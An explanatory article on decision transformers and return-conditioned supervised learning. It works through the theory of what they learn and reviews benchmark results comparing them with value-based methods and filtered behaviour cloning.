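# Decision transformers: their inductive biases and the difficulty of classifying what they learn

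## Sequence prediction, reinforcement learning and inductive bias

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions by predicting them. Its developers train it on records of past behaviour in a task, such as playing a game or making a robot walk, together with the score that each run went on to earn. To use the network, they specify the score they want, and it outputs an action likely to precede such a score in the records. The design, introduced in 2021, combines sequence prediction, the method behind language models, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward.

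The combination is hard to classify. A system trained on recorded behaviour ought to imitate that behaviour, but steering it with a requested score makes it look more like something that pursues the score. A third possibility is that the network models many different actors and the requested score merely picks one of them. These readings mostly imply the same behaviour in ordinary use but differ in unusual situations, which are the ones that matter for predicting whether the system will act like an agent.

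### Runs, rewards and recorded data

In a small maze, a runner starts at a fork where two corridors lead to the exit. The *state* is the square the runner stands on, and the *action* is the next move. Each move earns a *reward* of −1, and the move that reaches the exit earns an additional 10. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards, so a runner who gets out in four moves earns 6, one who needs eight earns 2, and one who is still in the maze when the run ends at twenty moves earns −20. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards still to come. For the four-move runner, it starts at 6 and rises to 7 after the first move, because the sum no longer includes that move's −1. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state.

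In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns from its own attempts at the maze. In health care or driving, a bad guess can hurt someone, so developers often use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no new attempts. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the records, and it may be a mixture of many people or programs of uneven skill.

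*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to use such records. Supervised learning trains a network to output the action that the recorded actor took in each state. If 80 per cent of the runners turned left at the fork, the clone turns left 80 per cent of the time, whether or not left was the better choice. Filtered behaviour cloning discards the low-scoring runs before training. In either form, the clone has no examples to follow in states the recorded actors never reached. For example, human drivers seldom leave the road, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting back onto it.

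*Temporal-difference learning* estimates how good each state is instead of copying anyone. The program keeps a value V(s) for every state s, meaning the return it expects from there on. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is the step size and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The term in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state, minus the old estimate. Suppose the estimated values are 9 for the square beside the exit and 0 for the square before it, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. Moving from the earlier square to the later one earns −1, so the earlier square's estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 9 − 0) = 4, and with repetition it approaches 8. In this way, value spreads backwards from the exit across squares that different runners visited. To choose moves,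 the program keeps a similar estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a weak point: it bases estimates on other estimates. When it learns only from fixed data, it may overrate an action that nobody tried, and it can't correct the error by trying the action itself. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) attributes the method's often severe failures on fixed data to such errors.

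### From the next word to the next action

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its characteristic part is *attention*, which computes a weighted mix of information at every position from that position and earlier ones. The weights depend on what the tokens are. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the data by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | all tokens so far). To produce text, software samples a token from the output probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

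The same procedure works on sequences that aren't made of words. A decision transformer is trained on repeating sequences of return-to-go, state and action, and learns to predict the actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the result as behaviour cloning with the return-to-go as an extra input. The future return is unknown when the model is used, so the user supplies a *target return*. After each action, the software reduces the target by the reward received and feeds the new value back in.

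The same method works with simpler networks, and its general name is *return-conditioned supervised learning*. A network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. To act, it predicts an action from the current state and a high return that the user supplies.

### What the data settle

How would such a model behave if training went perfectly? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked this out for unlimited data and a network able to represent any function. An *ideal predictor* of that sort outputs the exact conditional probabilities of the process that generated the records. By Bayes' rule, its probability of taking action a in state s, given a requested return g, is

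π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the behaviour policy and P(g | s, a) is the chance that a recorded run earned g after taking a in s. The predictor starts from what the recorded actors did and reweights it by how often each action preceded the requested score.

Suppose 80 per cent of the maze runners in the training data went left and 20 per cent went right. Both corridors allow an exit in four moves, but the left one is full of dead ends, so only 5 per cent of left-turners earned a return of 6, compared with half of right-turners. When the target is 6, turning right gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and turning left gets 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the predictor turns right about 71 per cent of the time. The other 29 per cent of the time, it turns left and can still earn 6, because it conditions on the target again at every square and so follows the route of the few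 left-turners who earned 6.

In a maze with no randomness, it therefore earns 6 every time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove more generally that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from the target is at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps, ε bounds the chance that a move has something other than its usual effect, and α (unrelated to the step size above) is the minimum share of recorded runs that earned the target from any given starting state. If ε is zero, there is no shortfall, as long as some recorded run earned that return. So hitting a recorded target in a predictable world follows from the objective and the data, and reveals nothing about the network.

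Suppose the maze also has a two-move shortcut, worth 8, which no recorded runner found. The formula is undefined for a target of 8, because both the numerator and the denominator, P(8 | s), are zero. A network that treats every target above 6 as 6 has the same training loss as an otherwise identical network that acts at random for those targets. The formula is also undefined in states that no recorded runner visited, and the training loss doesn't depend on what the network does there.

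This matters in practice because people usually ask for returns that are not in the recorded data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes setting the initial target above the maximum theoretical return as the usual practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above the data an "extrapolation request" and points out that the training objective does not constrain the response.

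Rare returns are an intermediate case. If three runs in a million earned 6, the data give only a little evidence about that target. The network has to generalize from runs with other returns, and how well that works depends on the network itself. In the finite-data guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive, the part of the error bound that depends on the number of runs shrinks only with the fourth root of that number, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

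### What inductive bias settles

*Inductive bias* here means whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another "other than strict consistency with the instances", and Gordon and desJardins later broadened his definition.

An inductive bias can favor some solutions without ruling out others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes fitting a long polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, to points that lie on a straight line. Countless choices of coefficients fit every point exactly. A penalty that grows with the order of each term makes the method pick the straight line, although it could still fit a curve to other data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. Neural networks seem to work largely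 in this way. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), on language models, holds that the hard limits on what a large network can represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits.

An experiment on return-conditioned models shows how much such a preference can affect performance. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) trained a decision transformer and a plain multilayer network without attention on recordings of a simulated two-legged walker, then set target returns above any in the data. The decision transformer's score held steady on all three data sets, but on the one with the weakest runs, the plain network's score dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point.

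They explained that the return enters the transformer as a separate token, so attention can give a strange value little weight, whereas the plain network mixes it with the rest of the input. To test this, they merged the return and the state into a single token. The altered transformer followed the target return closely but failed when the target went beyond the recorded range, much as the plain network had. This is strong evidence for inductive bias, since the recorded data were the same and only the encoding of the two inputs had changed. It also makes the original model's steadiness less impressive, because on this account the decision transformer copes with an absurd target by ignoring it.

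Developers can also change the objective so that it, rather than inductive bias, determines how the model responds to a very high target. Nguyen and colleagues took the plain network's best training runs, raised their returns above the recorded maximum, and trained the network to output the same recorded actions. This trains the network to imitate the best runs whenever the target is too high. Yang and Zhang instead train a Q function alongside the decision transformer and penalise the model whenever a higher target yields an action with a lower estimated value. They prove that, as the target grows without limit, the model's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value, assuming that the data cover all possible actions. If a user asks for a million points, the first system therefore acts roughly like an imitator and the second roughly like a maximiser, and the original prediction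 objective explains neither behaviour.

### Where the biases come from

The obvious source of inductive bias is the architecture. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) compares common building blocks. A fully connected layer assumes almost nothing about how its inputs relate, a convolutional layer assumes that neighbouring inputs belong together, and a recurrent layer reuses one operation at every time step. Transformers lack this recurrence. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) reports over 200,000 training runs on tasks such as keeping a running sum that wraps around at a fixed number. Transformers tended to learn each sequence length separately, while recurrent networks applied what they had learned at one length to others. A decision transformer that must work out its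 position from its past moves might therefore handle ten-move runs well but need new examples for fifteen-move runs. Data can make up for this, but transformers typically need much more of it than models with strong built-in assumptions, according to *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

The length of the context has a different kind of effect, because it changes the probability that the network is learning to predict. A network that receives only the present square can learn only what runners did on that square, while one that receives the last twenty moves can also infer what kind of runner made them. Context length therefore alters what even an ideal predictor would do, as well as what is easy for a real one to learn.

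Input encoding can affect the results and is easy to overlook. Merging two tokens was enough to reverse the walker result. *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a forum post about a small model in a grid world, reports that omitting one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own on-off input, strongly affected and hampered the algorithm the model learned.

The conditioning signal can be the sum of future rewards, the average reward per remaining step, or a value estimate learned by temporal differences. Most decision transformers also receive the earlier returns-to-go in the context. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that these are redundant because neighbouring entries differ only by a past reward, which adds no information about the current situation beyond what the observations and actions provide. In theory, a model loses nothing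 by dropping them, but a network trained on limited data could still learn to rely on them.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is another source of inductive bias, as are its settings. Battaglia and colleagues list optimisation algorithms, weight decay (a pull towards small weights) and data augmentation among the influences on what a network learns. To allow for this in their tests, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of learning rate and random seed at each data size and counted a task as learned if any of them succeeded. The optimiser is probably the least predictable of the five sources, and *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) says that the biases built into architectures, optimisers and loss functions may not all be well understood.

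### Three descriptions of the trained model

The *selective imitator* copies recorded runs whose returns resemble the target. On this view, a decision transformer performs filtered behaviour cloning, and the target return adjusts the filter. This view has some support from *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025), in which a plain network that cloned only the better runs matched or beat decision transformers where rewards are sparse.

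A *reward-seeking agent* chooses actions for the return they bring. It may have learned by imitation, but it has learned how to get reward, and it would drop a habit from the recorded data if that habit stopped producing reward. Formal definitions of agency are attempts to make this dependence on consequences measurable.

The *predictor of many agents* has learned all the actors in the data, and the target and context together determine which one it reproduces. The forum post "A mechanistic interpretability analysis of a gridworld agent" takes this view of Gato, a DeepMind model trained on recordings from many tasks, calling it a simulator of agents that is not itself an agent.

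Adding a hatch at the fork of the maze helps to tell the three apart. One time in ten, the hatch drops the runner at the exit for a return of 9. Otherwise, it leads to a pit and a return of −20. Its average return is about −17, far worse than the return from walking carefully down either corridor.

| Situation | Selective imitator | Reward-seeking agent | Predictor of many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
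| Low target (−20) | Wanders as the worst runs did | Heads for the exit anyway | Acts like a weak runner |
| Target above every record (8) | Repeats the best runs and earns 6 | Looks for a route nobody took | Acts like an imagined better runner, or erratically |
| Chance affects the score (target 9, with the hatch) | Jumps into the hatch | Takes a safe corridor | Jumps into the hatch, as the lucky runners did |
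| The exit moves | Runs to the old exit | Goes to the new exit, or searches for it | Does what recorded runners did when lost, if any were |

If the target were 6 and the maze were unchanged, all three columns would be the same. A high score at a high target that appears in the data is therefore weak evidence for any of the three.

Tests with low targets give ambiguous results. Yang and Zhang varied the target for several existing models, averaging thirty runs at each setting, and the scores hardly changed on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. According to the table, a reward-seeking agent would ignore a low target, but so would a network that had never learned to use the target and simply cloned the average run. Flat scores near the average of the data suggest cloning, while flat scores well above the best recorded run would be hard to explain without some pursuit of reward. An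 agent might also aim to hit the target exactly. If asked for −20, it would deliberately waste time by any means available, including ones that no runner ever used.

Random outcomes make it easier to distinguish seeking a high average return from the other two descriptions. Every recorded return of 9 came through the hatch, so an ideal predictor conditioned on 9 always takes the hatch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states the general rule: where outcomes are random, conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high expectation. The imitator also takes the hatch, so this example doesn't distinguish it from the predictor.

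The history of the run can distinguish an imitator from a predictor. Suppose the runner has bumped into three walls and the target return is still high. The imitator matches on the current square and the return, so it copies the good runs that passed through that square. The predictor also conditions on the bumps, which suggest a clumsy runner, so it predicts more clumsy moves except where the target return rules them out. With enough context and unlimited data, the predictor's output is the correct conditional probability, so the predictor description holds by construction in recorded situations. Whether a finite network gets that far is an empirical question.

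That guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. If the exit moves and no recorded runner faced a missing exit, the ideal predictor is undefined again, as it was for a return of 8. A network could then show any of the three behaviours in the last row of the table and still have a perfect training loss, so its inductive biases determine which one it shows.

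## The original Decision Transformer of 2021

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested whether sequence prediction could replace the usual methods of reinforcement learning altogether. Other researchers had already used transformers in reinforcement learning programs, but those programs still learned from value estimates. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a transformer without value estimates.

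### The token sequence and the training loss

Each step of a run becomes three tokens, always in the same order:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ is the state and aₜ is the action. Chen and colleagues used the return-to-go instead of the reward because they wanted the action to depend on future rewards. Each step is ordered R̂ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, so the network predicts aₜ from R̂ₜ, sₜ and earlier steps, without access to the state that followed.

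The network receives only the last K steps, as 3K tokens. K was 30 for most of the video games and 20 for the walking robots. Each kind of token has its own layer, which turns the token into a list of 128 numbers, and the system adds a learned code for the time step. A small version of GPT, the architecture behind OpenAI's language models, then processes these lists. For the robots, it had three layers with one attention head each.

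The loss is computed only on actions, by comparing the output at the position of each sₜ with the recorded action aₜ. In games with a few buttons, the loss is −log p(aₜ | R̂ₜ, sₜ, earlier tokens), averaged over the K steps. For robots, whose actions are continuous numbers, it is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns but found that this didn't improve performance. A decision transformer may still learn what its actions lead to, but such knowledge lowers the loss only where it helps to predict the recorded action.

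The squared loss trains the model to predict the average of the recorded actions. If half the runs with a given history and return passed a pillar on the left and half on the right, that average is to walk into the pillar. The game version avoids this by giving each action its own probability.

### The test loop

In the maze described earlier, where each move costs 1 and the exit pays 10, suppose the user asks for 6 and the network makes a mistake on its third move:

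| Step | Return-to-go supplied | Square | Action | Reward | New return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Fork | Right | −1 | 6 − (−1) = 7 |
| 2 | 7 | First corridor square | Forward | −1 | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| 3 | 8 | Second corridor square | Into the wall | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |

Ordinary software does the subtraction, appends the new tokens to the sequence and drops any that are more than K steps old. After two moves, the numbers match those of a recorded four-move runner. After the third, the runner is still on the second corridor square, two moves from the exit. The best possible remaining return there is 8, but the target has gone up to 9. No recorded run contains that combination, so the data no longer determine what the network does next.

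In a game with positive rewards, the target instead falls as the model scores. If the user asks for 10 points and the model collects them before the game ends, the target reaches 0. An ideal predictor then copies recorded players who scored nothing from that point on, whereas a reward-seeking agent would keep scoring.

Chen and colleagues chose the target returns by hand, which required knowing roughly what a good score was. Among the games, they used roughly the best recorded return for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the best for Qbert and Seaquest. For the robots, they used an expert's return, except on HalfCheetah, where half the expert's return worked better.

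### Upside-down reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) had already proposed giving a network the desired reward as an input. An ordinary value network takes an action and predicts the reward, whereas Schmidhuber's takes a desired reward and a time limit and outputs an action. Any stretch of past behaviour can then serve as an example of how to get the reward it got in the time it took. By Schmidhuber's count, one run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million such examples.

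Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues implemented the proposal in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their test loop subtracts each reward from the desired return, as the decision transformer's does, and also shortens the time limit by one step. On a simulated lunar lander, negative rewards could raise the desired return above anything achievable, as in the third row of the table, so they capped it at an estimate of the maximum.

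Unlike the decision transformer, their system gathered its own data. It trained on only the best runs so far, then set a target return between those runs' average and one standard deviation above it. The new runs were added to the collection, and the cycle repeated. Although the network only learned to follow commands, this cycle pushed towards higher reward. A decision transformer trained on a fixed set of records has no such cycle.

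Srivastava and colleagues also found that training depended heavily on the architecture. Plain networks that received the command alongside the state were extremely hard to train reliably, so the researchers switched to layers in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes the command difficult to ignore. They concluded that the training objective alone "isn't sufficient". The decision transformer has no such safeguard against ignoring its target, which is one token among many. Later experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention can give that token very little weight.

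### What an ideal predictor would do

The reweighting formula given earlier follows from the definition of conditional probability, because the chance of both taking action a and earning return g is the chance of taking a, times the chance of earning g after it:

P(a | s, g) = P(a, g | s) / P(g | s) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

For a decision transformer, s stands for everything in the context, including the earlier steps. Srivastava and colleagues express the same quantity in terms of counts, as the share of recorded stretches starting in s and earning g whose first action is a.

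The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula does not compute which action has the highest value. It also gives zero probability to any action that no recorded actor took, whatever the target.

An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how far this can be from maximisation, even in a game without chance. The game can be pictured as two rooms, one rich and one poor. The player enters one of them and then earns 1 point for every further step in the rich room, or half a point for every further step in the poor room. The rich room is better, but the recorded players stayed in it with a probability of only 0.1 at each step, compared with 0.5 in the poor room.

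To earn k points, a player must stay for k steps in the rich room or 2k steps in the poor room. The chances of earning exactly k are therefore in the ratio 0.1ᵏ to 0.5²ᵏ, which is the same as 0.1ᵏ to 0.25ᵏ. If the recorded players entered the two rooms equally often, the ideal predictor behaves as follows:

- With a target of 1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.25, so it enters the rich room 29 per cent of the time.
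- With a target of 3, they are 0.001 and about 0.0156, which gives 6 per cent.
- With a target of 5, they are 0.00001 and about 0.00098, which gives 1 per cent.

Raising the target makes the predictor more likely to enter the poor room. As in the maze, it still earns the return the user asked for, here by staying in the room until it reaches the target. It switches to the rich room only when the target exceeds the most it can earn in the poor room, which is 10 points in a 20-step game. By Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, the chance that a recorded run earns more than that is at most one in ten billion.

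The low figure is a correct prediction of what the recorded players did when they earned 5 points. Any maximisation has to come from the user, who can ask for the highest return in the data. This works only if that return appears often enough for the network to learn from it.

### The Trajectory Transformer

A second system from June 2021, the Trajectory Transformer, is an example of explicit maximisation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained a transformer to predict everything in the trajectory, including the states, the rewards and the return-to-go. The system sorts each number in a state or action into one of 100 bins and treats the bins as tokens. The loss covers all the tokens in the trajectory, so the network has to learn how the world responds to actions. In one test on a simulated humanoid, its predictions were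 still visually indistinguishable from the real movement after 100 steps.

The system chooses each action by searching. It extends many possible futures step by step, typically keeping the best 256 and looking 15 steps ahead. It ranks them by predicted reward so far plus predicted return-to-go, takes the first action of the top-ranked future, and then searches again. Because the network generates the candidates, they rarely include actions unlike the recorded ones.

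Janner and colleagues can also rank the futures by probability instead of reward, which makes the method imitate the behaviour in its training data. With networks trained on expert data, this version earned 104 and 109 per cent of the expert's score on two robots. A trained Trajectory Transformer can therefore either imitate or plan for reward, depending on a scoring rule outside the network. The decision transformer has no search to inspect or switch off, so if it looks ahead at all, it does so inside the network while computing a single action.

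### The results of 2021

Chen and colleagues mainly compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), one of the strongest offline methods of the time. CQL is a temporal-difference method that lowers its value estimates for actions that the data don't support. Chen and colleagues took its scores on the standard benchmarks from earlier papers.

On Atari video games, the training data were 500,000 steps, 1 per cent of what an earlier game-playing program had seen while it learned, so they mix play from different stages of its training. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer, the decision transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout, against 211.1 for CQL. It scored slightly lower than CQL on Pong (106.1 against 111.9) and far lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). These scores are averages of three training runs, and the Breakout scores varied so much between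 runs (±97.5) that the decision transformer's lead there is uncertain.

A behaviour clone with the same architecture but no return tokens scored 138.9 on Breakout and 17.3 on Qbert. Adding the return target therefore seems to have helped a lot on Breakout and not at all on Qbert. All three descriptions of the trained model could fit the gain on Breakout, but none predicts the failure on Qbert. With so little data, how well the network generalises may matter more than which description is right.

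The robot results are more informative. D4RL is a standard collection of offline datasets, and its walking tasks combine three simulated robots with three kinds of data. The decision transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine, where 100 is an expert, and Chen and colleagues reported 63.9 for CQL. Janner and colleagues gave the same score for the decision transformer but used a later source for CQL, which put it at 77.6. By that comparison, the decision transformer was slightly behind. Averaging over the robots shows where the differences lie:

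| Data | Decision transformer | Behaviour clone | CQL, in Chen and colleagues | CQL, in Janner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| A learner's history up to mediocre level | 62.0 | 22.9 | 40.5 | 72.6 |
| Half mediocre, half expert | 100.8 | 58.7 | 90.7 | 101.9 |
| All nine datasets | 74.7 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 77.6 |

The decision transformer did no better than a clone on data from a single mediocre policy, but scored about 40 points higher than the clone when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. The reweighting formula predicts this pattern, since selecting by return helps most when the data contains better behaviour to select. The pattern fits both the selective imitator and the predictor of many agents. An agent that had worked out how to earn reward might also have improved on the mediocre policy, but the decision transformer's failure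 to do so is only weak evidence against the agent reading, because CQL didn't improve on that policy either.

Key-to-Door tests whether a method can connect an action with a reward that arrives much later. The player passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and is rewarded for reaching the door only if they picked up the key. Random actions succeed 3.1 per cent of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 runs of random actions, the decision transformer succeeded in 94.6 per cent of runs and CQL in 13.3 per cent. With 1,000 training runs, the figures were 71.8 and 13.1 per cent.

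The formula explains this result without assuming that the network discovered a purpose in random behaviour. The agent picked up the key in every successful run, so an ideal predictor conditioned on success always picks it up. A clone trained only on the successful runs did equally well, at 95.1 per cent. All three descriptions can therefore account for the result.

In another test, Chen and colleagues took the data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and moved all the reward to the last step of each run. On the data that included expert runs, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. On the other two Hopper datasets, the decision transformer lost 4 and 7 points. With delayed rewards, the test loop has nothing to subtract from the target until the end, so the target stays constant during the run. Hopper evidently doesn't need the running updates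 much. Delaying rewards can't affect a clone, which never uses them, and a selective imitator needs only the total for each run. The robustness is therefore what one would expect from imitation, but it doesn't rule out an agent, because a network could also learn to pursue reward from run totals.

### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues also varied the target return widely and recorded the returns the model achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task and nearly equal on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Srivastava and colleagues had found a correlation of about 0.98 on the lunar lander task, although some of their trained networks failed to produce very low scores when given very low targets.

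An agent that optimized only for maximum reward would ignore a low target, so these results count against that reading, at least within the recorded range. They are easily explained if the model is a selective imitator or a predictor of many agents, and they would also fit an agent that aims for exactly the requested score.

The match isn't universal, since Yang and Zhang found flat HalfCheetah scores for several models. Chen and colleagues' robot tests used the learner's history, in which returns vary widely. A network trained on a narrower range of returns would gain less from using the target, which may explain some of the difference.

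On Seaquest, the model scored above the best recorded return when it was given a target above that return. Chen and colleagues call this extrapolation. A model that strictly imitates whole recorded runs shouldn't be able to do this, but an agent might, as might a predictor that models a better player than those recorded.

This is hard to interpret, however. Chen and colleagues describe their Seaquest target of 1,450 as about five times the best recorded return, which would put the record near 290. The clone, which had no target, averaged 969 points, so it would also have beaten the record. For Qbert, the same calculation gives a record of 500, and the clone scored 2,464, so the recorded returns may be on a different scale from the test scores. In any case, the decision transformer's Seaquest score was only 2.5 per cent of the way from random play to a professional gamer's score. Beating such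 weak records is poor evidence of a general ability to seek reward.

*Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (Wang, 2026) shows that a model can respond to a target return without achieving a higher one. Wang trained decision transformers to predict the genre of the next film a viewer would watch, with the viewer's next 20 ratings as the return. Raising all 20 return labels in the context from a low to a high value increased the share of crime films among the predictions by 23.6 percentage points. Raising only the current label increased it by 1.8 points, and the ratings of correctly predicted films hardly changed. On a second dataset, of anime, no genre's share changed by more than 0.3 points, even when all the labels changed.

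These were single predictions on recorded histories, so they don't show what would happen in the full test loop. Even so, they show that a change in behaviour is not enough to establish control over reward. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* removes the older labels and reports that feeding in their whole history harms performance.

Chen and colleagues also built a variant that predicts its own return. In the Key-to-Door task, they withheld the initial target and trained the network to output return tokens as well as actions. The network revised its estimated chance of success during the episode, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the player picked up the key or reached the door. The architecture can therefore learn to track consequences, which an agent would have to do but a predictor of many agents could also do. In this test, the estimates served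 as forecasts and were not used to choose actions.

In a small route-finding example, the software did use the network's return forecasts to choose actions. The push towards high reward again came from outside the network, because the software multiplied the estimated probability of each return by the tenth power of a score that is higher for shorter routes before picking a target. For routes of up to ten steps, this weighting favours a two-step route over an eight-step one by a factor of 59,049.

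### The design in 2026

Some recent systems keep the 2021 design almost unchanged. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) uses it to control traffic lights for emergency vehicles, where trial and error on real streets would be dangerous. A dispatcher sets the target return, and the software subtracts each reward from it as the vehicle advances. High targets clear the way aggressively, while low ones limit disruption to other traffic. At extreme settings, the remaining target drifted outside the range of the training data in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, but the problem may be more common on larger or irregular road networks.

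*Robo-ValueRL* (2026) applies the idea to a robot that follows written instructions. A separate model estimates how good each recorded action was, and training adds that rating to the instruction as text. In use, the prompt specifies high-quality actions. This design brings back a learned value estimate, which Chen and colleagues had removed.

Online advertising is a harder setting, because the market keeps changing and nobody knows what return is achievable. *DRIVE* (2026) still trains its bidding model on sequences of return-to-go, state and action, each typically covering one day of bidding. In *TUGB*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) dropped the return tokens from the system that the retailer JD.com now uses for its search advertising. They first train a transformer to imitate past bids, then improve it with reinforcement learning in a simulated market, adding a penalty wherever several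 versions of the simulator disagree. They describe the change as one from "a passive imitator" to an optimising decision-maker, and rely on reinforcement learning to achieve it.

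## Comparisons with plain networks and with imitation of the best runs

The simplest behaviour clone is a plain network that receives only the current state. A decision transformer uses a transformer instead, and it also receives the last several steps and the return-to-go. Any of these three differences could account for its scores, and they suggest different descriptions of the model. If the return label accounts for most of the performance, and discarding the bad runs before training would have the same effect, selective imitation explains the behaviour well enough. If the history matters, the network may be using it to infer whose behaviour it is continuing, as a predictor of many agents would.

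### Filtering the runs by hand

If every run ends in success or failure, with a return of 1 or 0, an ideal predictor conditioned on a return of 1 gives each action a probability equal to its share among the successful runs that passed through the current state. A clone trained only on the successful runs learns the same probabilities, so the two methods produce the same policy given unlimited data and the same inputs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) accordingly puts filtering and return conditioning in one family of methods.

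When rewards arrive at every step, filtering runs and conditioning on return-to-go differ slightly. A filter selects runs by their total return, whereas the return-to-go counts only the rewards still to come. In the maze, a runner who wastes six moves at the fork and then walks straight out earns 0, so a strict filter drops the run. The decision transformer still trains on it, and once the runner sets off, the label is 6, the same as for a perfect runner.

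Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with imitation of the best runs on eight robot datasets from the D4RL experiments. They ranked the recorded runs by return and trained clones on the top 10, 25, 40 or 100 per cent of the data. The clones averaged 56.7, 52.7, 49.4 and 39.5 respectively. The decision transformer, trained on all the data, averaged 56.1.

Filtering made little difference on data from a single mediocre policy, where the runs are much alike. It could make a large difference on a learner's history. On HalfCheetah's, the clone scored 4.3 when trained on all the data and 40.8 when trained on the top tenth, compared with 36.6 for the decision transformer. The decision transformer and the 10 per cent clone had similar average scores but differed widely on some datasets. The decision transformer did better on Hopper's learner history (82.7 against 70.6) and worse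 on that of Reacher, a simulated arm (18.0 against 33.1). The two methods evidently didn't learn the same policy on every dataset.

Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can pick the best percentage of runs to imitate without testing the resulting policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. This is a fair objection to filtering as a practical method, although they also chose the decision transformer's target returns by hand.

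### Atari and the value of history

Filtering did much worse on Atari, where the top tenth of the small dataset is only about 50,000 steps. On Breakout, adding worse runs raised the clone's score from 28.5 with 10 per cent of the data to 73.5, 108.2 and finally 138.9 with all of it. The decision transformer scored 267.5. Even a bad player's games can teach a network what the ball and the paddle look like, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer generalises better by using all the runs, including those unlike the ones the user is asking for.

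Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found further signs that the amount of data is the main limit on performance in these games. Using five times as much data multiplied the decision transformer's average Atari score by 2.5, while adding layers without adding data had no reliable effect.

The Atari experiments also allow a rough separation of the return label from the history. The clone of the full dataset is a decision transformer without the label. Chen and colleagues also trained a version that kept the label but saw only one step:

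| Game | Decision transformer | Without the return label | With one step of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Removing the history hurt performance far more than removing the label on every game except Qbert, where all three versions played badly. In Pong, the one-step model was barely better than random play. This is some evidence against the view that a decision transformer is a clone with a return filter, since the filter mattered less than the history here.

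Chen and colleagues conjecture that the history lets the network identify which policy produced the actions, which would make the model a predictor of many agents. The Atari recordings mix stages of one program's training, so the same screen can be followed by different moves, and the previous thirty steps help identify the stage.

The scores alone can't confirm this. Recognising the recorded player should improve predictions of that player's moves, but it is less obvious why it should improve play, because in a real game the history consists of the model's own moves. Chen and colleagues allow that the benefit may come from the training process instead. A thirty-step example contains thirty actions to predict rather than one, so the one-step model may have learned from less data per update. The need to see motion is a less likely explanation, since each input already combined several recent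 frames. A more direct test would be to give the model a weak player's history and a high target, and see how well it plays.

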